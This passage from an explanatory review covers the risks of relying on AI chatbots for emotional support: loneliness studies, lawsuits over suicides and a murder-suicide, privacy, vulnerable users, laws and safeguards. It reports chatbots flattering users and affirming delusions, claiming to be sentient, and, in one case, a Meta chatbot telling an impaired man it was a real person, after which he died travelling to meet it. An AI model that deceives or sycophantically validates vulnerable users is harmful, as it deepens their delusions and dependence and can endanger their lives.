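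Two other experiments are less reassuring. beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* gives the abstract of a study by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues, who had people text daily with either a supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen human peer. Texting with the peer reduced loneliness more, perhaps partly because the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, describes an experiment from the research network CESifo that tracked more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks. It found that people may feel better about a conversation with a chatbot but end up lonelier.

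Longer studies are observational. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed adults in four Western countries for a year. According to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 people took part and 979 completed all four surveys. Increases in social chatbot use predicted more loneliness later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. Chatbot use did not predict a significant decline on a broader measure of social connection, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

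Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and sustained use went with lower well-being. Most of that link ran through time spent with other people in person. The size of this path can be worked out from the team's figures. A user one standard deviation above average in intensity spent about 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each standard deviation of such time went with about 0.14 more well-being:

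0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02 standard deviations of well-being

That average difference is very small, but the effect on a few people may be large. Almost two-thirds of the original group never answered the second survey. Zhang's team measured chatbot use and human contact at the same follow-up, so they can't tell whether the app replaced human contact or whether people with little company used the app more.

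The standard safeguard against overuse is a reminder to take a break, and some laws now require one every three hours. The heaviest user in the OpenAI and MIT study averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so such a reminder would not have helped a typical participant. If longer use does cause dependence, the dependence seems to start well before the reminder would appear.

People can also lose a character they rely on when the company behind it fails. Character.AI, which had more than 20 million monthly users, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. It said it would wind the platform down if nobody made a workable offer to keep it running, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026).

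### Delusions and suicidal crises

If someone has spent weeks telling a chatbot that their family is spying on them, much of that conversation may shape its next reply, and a sycophantic model will tend to build on the story. A friend would probably become alarmed eventually and tell somebody.

Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, cite a test of 38 models in which GPT-4o affirmed claims that suggested psychosis 68% of the time. They also quote OpenAI's admission that an April 2025 update to the model had begun "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* analyzed 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in about a fifth of their messages.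 These logs show how a delusional spiral develops, but they can't be used to estimate how common such spirals are, because the researchers chose people who reported harm.

The best available figures come from developers. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. The groups may overlap. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, which puts roughly 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two. These estimates cover people who were in trouble while using ChatGPT, many of whom would have been in trouble without it and some of whom it may have helped.

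In January 2026, Anthropic reported that about one in 1,300 Claude conversations had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance by confirming an unfounded theory. Users tended to rate such conversations favourably at the time.

The lawsuits describe individual cases in much more detail, but they contain only one side's allegations. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that a relationship with its chatbots had drawn him away from his family, and that the platform did not respond adequately when he wrote about harming himself. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to settle her case and four others in January 2026, on undisclosed terms. No court decided whether the chatbots had contributed to his death.

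Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son. They say ChatGPT encouraged him and gave him information about methods. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It argues that he broke the terms of use, that he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11, and that the complaint quotes his chats selectively, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. The family's lawyer called the response "disturbing".

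Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. His estate and hers are both suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT fed his belief that she was spying on him. In April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's case continue alongside hers, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge was deciding whether the two suits duplicated each other, not what had caused the deaths.

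The number of cases has grown quickly. A San Francisco judge coordinated 13 of them early in 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would exempt the company from the stricter rules on defective products.

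Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida filed a similar suit in June (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. They also cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as ways of building dependency. The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to one set of allegations than to eight independent ones.

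Developers' main safeguard is to train the model to recognise a crisis and refer the person to help. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that, on its own tests, an updated GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. For psychosis and mania, it reported a rise from 27% to 92%. Newer models have since replaced that one. The clinicians who helped judge the replies agreed with one another about what was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

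A referral may also have no effect on the person. In the Raine case, OpenAI says that ChatGPT urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help. If that is right, it counts against the idea that ChatGPT ignored the danger, but it also shows how little repeated referrals can achieve while the conversation continues.

### Telling a company what you would tell a friend

People open up to someone who seems to understand them. When they confide in a chatbot, what they say also goes to the company that runs it, which may store it, train models on it or have to give it to a court.

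Cao's team interviewed 21 American chatbot users, all of whom had found a chatbot empathic. The interviewees divided empathy into understanding, sharing feelings, caring, expressing and helping. Most thought a chatbot couldn't share their feelings or care about them. Almost all said they told a chatbot more when it seemed empathic, and some had told one about grief or trauma. One woman whose father had died talked to a chatbot at length about her grief and valued its memory of earlier conversations.

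These users knew they were talking to a machine, which counts against the idea that people overshare because they mistake it for a person. For some, knowing this made confiding easier, since there was nobody to be embarrassed in front of. A few assumed that a chatbot built for emotional support would guard their data more carefully, but that purpose doesn't imply better data protection.

Most participants took no steps to protect themselves. A few avoided voice conversations because they found it too easy to get carried away. When asked what they wanted, they mentioned automatic deletion, passwords on private conversations, and independent checks that deleted chats were gone. Some also wanted to control when a chatbot brought up old disclosures. One man had asked about grief after his father died, and didn't want the chatbot to offer sympathy later when he needed a quick answer in the same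 chat.

Twenty-one interviews can't show how common any of this is, and people may misremember how much they shared. An experiment that varied a chatbot's empathy and measured how much people disclosed would be stronger evidence. But the risk to the data is real. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* notes that the company's privacy policy allows it to disclose chat transcripts and voice recordings in connection with a sale. Users can delete their accounts, but they need to hear about the sale in time. Utah law protects users more directly. Since May 2025, it has barred suppliers of mental health chatbots from selling or sharing users' identifiable health information, with some exceptions. It may not cover a general-purpose assistant that people happen to confide in.

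### Getting out of practice

Desmond Ong calls another possible harm "emotional offloading". If the carer takes every bad evening to a chatbot, she may never learn to calm herself, to ask her brother for help, or to apologise after a quarrel. Perry says in the Harvard Gazette discussion that friends sometimes tell people to get out of bed or to say sorry, and that people grow through that friction even though they dislike it.

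There is very little evidence for this. In the Association for Psychological Science article, Ong says psychologists wonder about it, by analogy with students who let AI write their essays. The surveys of Character.AI users measured how much time people spent with others, not how well they got on. And some uses of AI seem to build skill, such as the coaching that helped Kumar's participants write more supportive messages.

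It is plausible but untested that people who confide in chatbots lose practice at handling disagreement and stress. Researchers could test this by recruiting such people, having half of them stop for two months, and then seeing how everyone handles a staged disagreement or a stressful task without a chatbot. The usual proposal for preventing this loss of practice is to design chatbots that encourage users to talk to other people. De Freitas wants apps to do this and to let users rehearse difficult conversations, and ElliQ already prompts its owners to ring relatives. It is unclear whether a company that earns money from conversations with its chatbot would want users to talk to other people instead.

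### Who faces more risk

Many of the best-known lawsuits involve teenagers, and Duffy cites a Pew survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they used chatbots daily. Teenagers are also still learning how to form relationships, so any loss of practice could harm them more than it would adults. But lawsuits are a poor guide to relative risk, since a child's death is more likely than an adult's to reach a court and the news. Adults have died too. CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges* covers the case of Austin Gordon, who was 40.

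Statistical evidence is stronger for isolation as a risk factor. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) cites several studies in which heavy, emotionally dependent use was worse for people who already lacked human support. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) describes a Stanford study of more than 1,000 Character.AI users, in which people with small social networks who turned to chatbots for friendship had poor well-being. These may be the same people who get the most relief from a single conversation. Most of the evidence on isolated older people concerns devices such as ElliQ, whose users report benefits. Nobody has shown that isolated older people fare worse than isolated people of other ages.

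Evidence on dementia is even scarcer, though telling people that they are talking to an AI can do little for someone who doesn't remember being told. Reuters reported in 2025 on Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old American with cognitive problems after a stroke. A Meta chatbot had told him it was a real person and invited him to visit, although the chat carried a notice that its messages were generated by AI. He fell on the way and died of his injuries.

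The argument that chatbots can harm people with psychosis is based on cases such as Soelberg's and on the idea that a chatbot that agrees with false beliefs is most dangerous to someone who is forming them. Researchers haven't yet compared outcomes for people with psychosis who use chatbots and those who don't. This gap matters because becoming unwell may itself lead a person to talk to a chatbot more.

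### What the rules require

The main laws written for companion and therapy chatbots took effect within about a year of one another.

| Place | In force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy; they may use AI for support tasks, but not to talk to clients therapeutically or detect their emotions |
| New York | 5 November 2025 | Companions must tell users that they are not human, at the start and at least every three hours, and operators must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services |
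| California (SB 243) | 1 January 2026 | Operators must disclose that a companion is AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and publish a protocol on suicide; users known to be minors get a reminder every three hours to take a break |
| China | 15 July 2026 | Providers of human-like AI services must identify them as AI and guard against dependence, with extra protection for minors |

California's law also lets people harmed by a violation sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These counts will be useful, but they won't show whether anyone reached a counsellor.

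Illinois went furthest on therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Its ban on detecting clients' emotions would stop a therapist from using even an accurate detector. The law exempts self-help materials and peer support, and a general assistant that isn't offered as therapy may not be covered. The carer could therefore still have much the same conversation with ChatGPT as before. Pennsylvania instead sued Character.AI in May 2026 over a chatbot that had allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and given a fake licence number.

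China's internet regulator proposed the most interventionist rules. Its December 2025 draft called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use and for a human to take over when a user spoke of suicide. It would also have banned companies from imitating an older user's relatives. A daughter might welcome that ban, or she might see imitation as the only way to comfort a mother who keeps asking for her late husband.

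The United States has no comparable federal law. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. This fact-finding study can't penalise anyone, though it could lead to cases. In October 2025 senators introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban companion chatbots for minors. A presidential order that December aimed to challenge state AI laws, but said its proposed federal framework should leave state child-safety rules in place. In October 2026, PYMNTS's *Eight States Bring Parallel Lawsuits Against OpenAI Over Safety Issues* still described the states as acting in the absence of federal regulation.

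### Have the protections been tested?

Most of the protections for people who come to rely on artificial empathy haven't been tested to see whether people who get them come to less harm than people who don't.

Disclosure is the protection with the most relevant evidence, and that evidence is discouraging. In Rubin's experiments, people rated a reply as less empathetic when told that AI wrote it, so the information does register. But the people Cao interviewed already knew they were talking to an AI and confided in it anyway. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026) that repeated reminders could even distress isolated users by stressing that no human is there, though this has yet to be tested in a trial. Disclosure still seems right because it is honest, whatever its effect on dependence.

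Age limits work only if companies know which users are children. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots in late 2025, and OpenAI has added parental controls. But California's break reminders apply only to users the operator knows are minors, and the state lawsuits accuse OpenAI of doing too little to find out. Stricter checks would mean collecting identity documents or face scans, which adds to the privacy problem. It is also unclear whether teenagers who lose one app turn to their friends or to a less careful app.

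Handing a crisis over to a person is the protection closest to what a concerned friend would do. Staff in the Therabot trial did this, but for only 106 people. It would be much harder at ChatGPT's scale. Suppose a detector identifies 99% of users who are planning suicide and clears 99% of everyone else. With 800 million weekly users, of whom 0.15% are at risk, it would flag about 1.2 million people correctly and 8 million by mistake each week. Only 13% of its alarms would be right. If a trained person spent 20 minutes on each alarm, the company would need about 76,000 full-time staff.

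A company could narrow this down by having the chatbot ask a direct question first and calling only those who confirm they are in danger. It could also let users choose in advance someone to contact. Babel's *Матір загиблої дівчини подала до суду на OpenAI*, a Ukrainian report, says that OpenAI added a feature in May 2026 that can contact another person when a user reports suicidal intentions, but that some of these features work only for adults who opt in. The carer could name her sister. Someone with nobody to name would need a service that would answer, and a 15-year-old would need a different safeguard.
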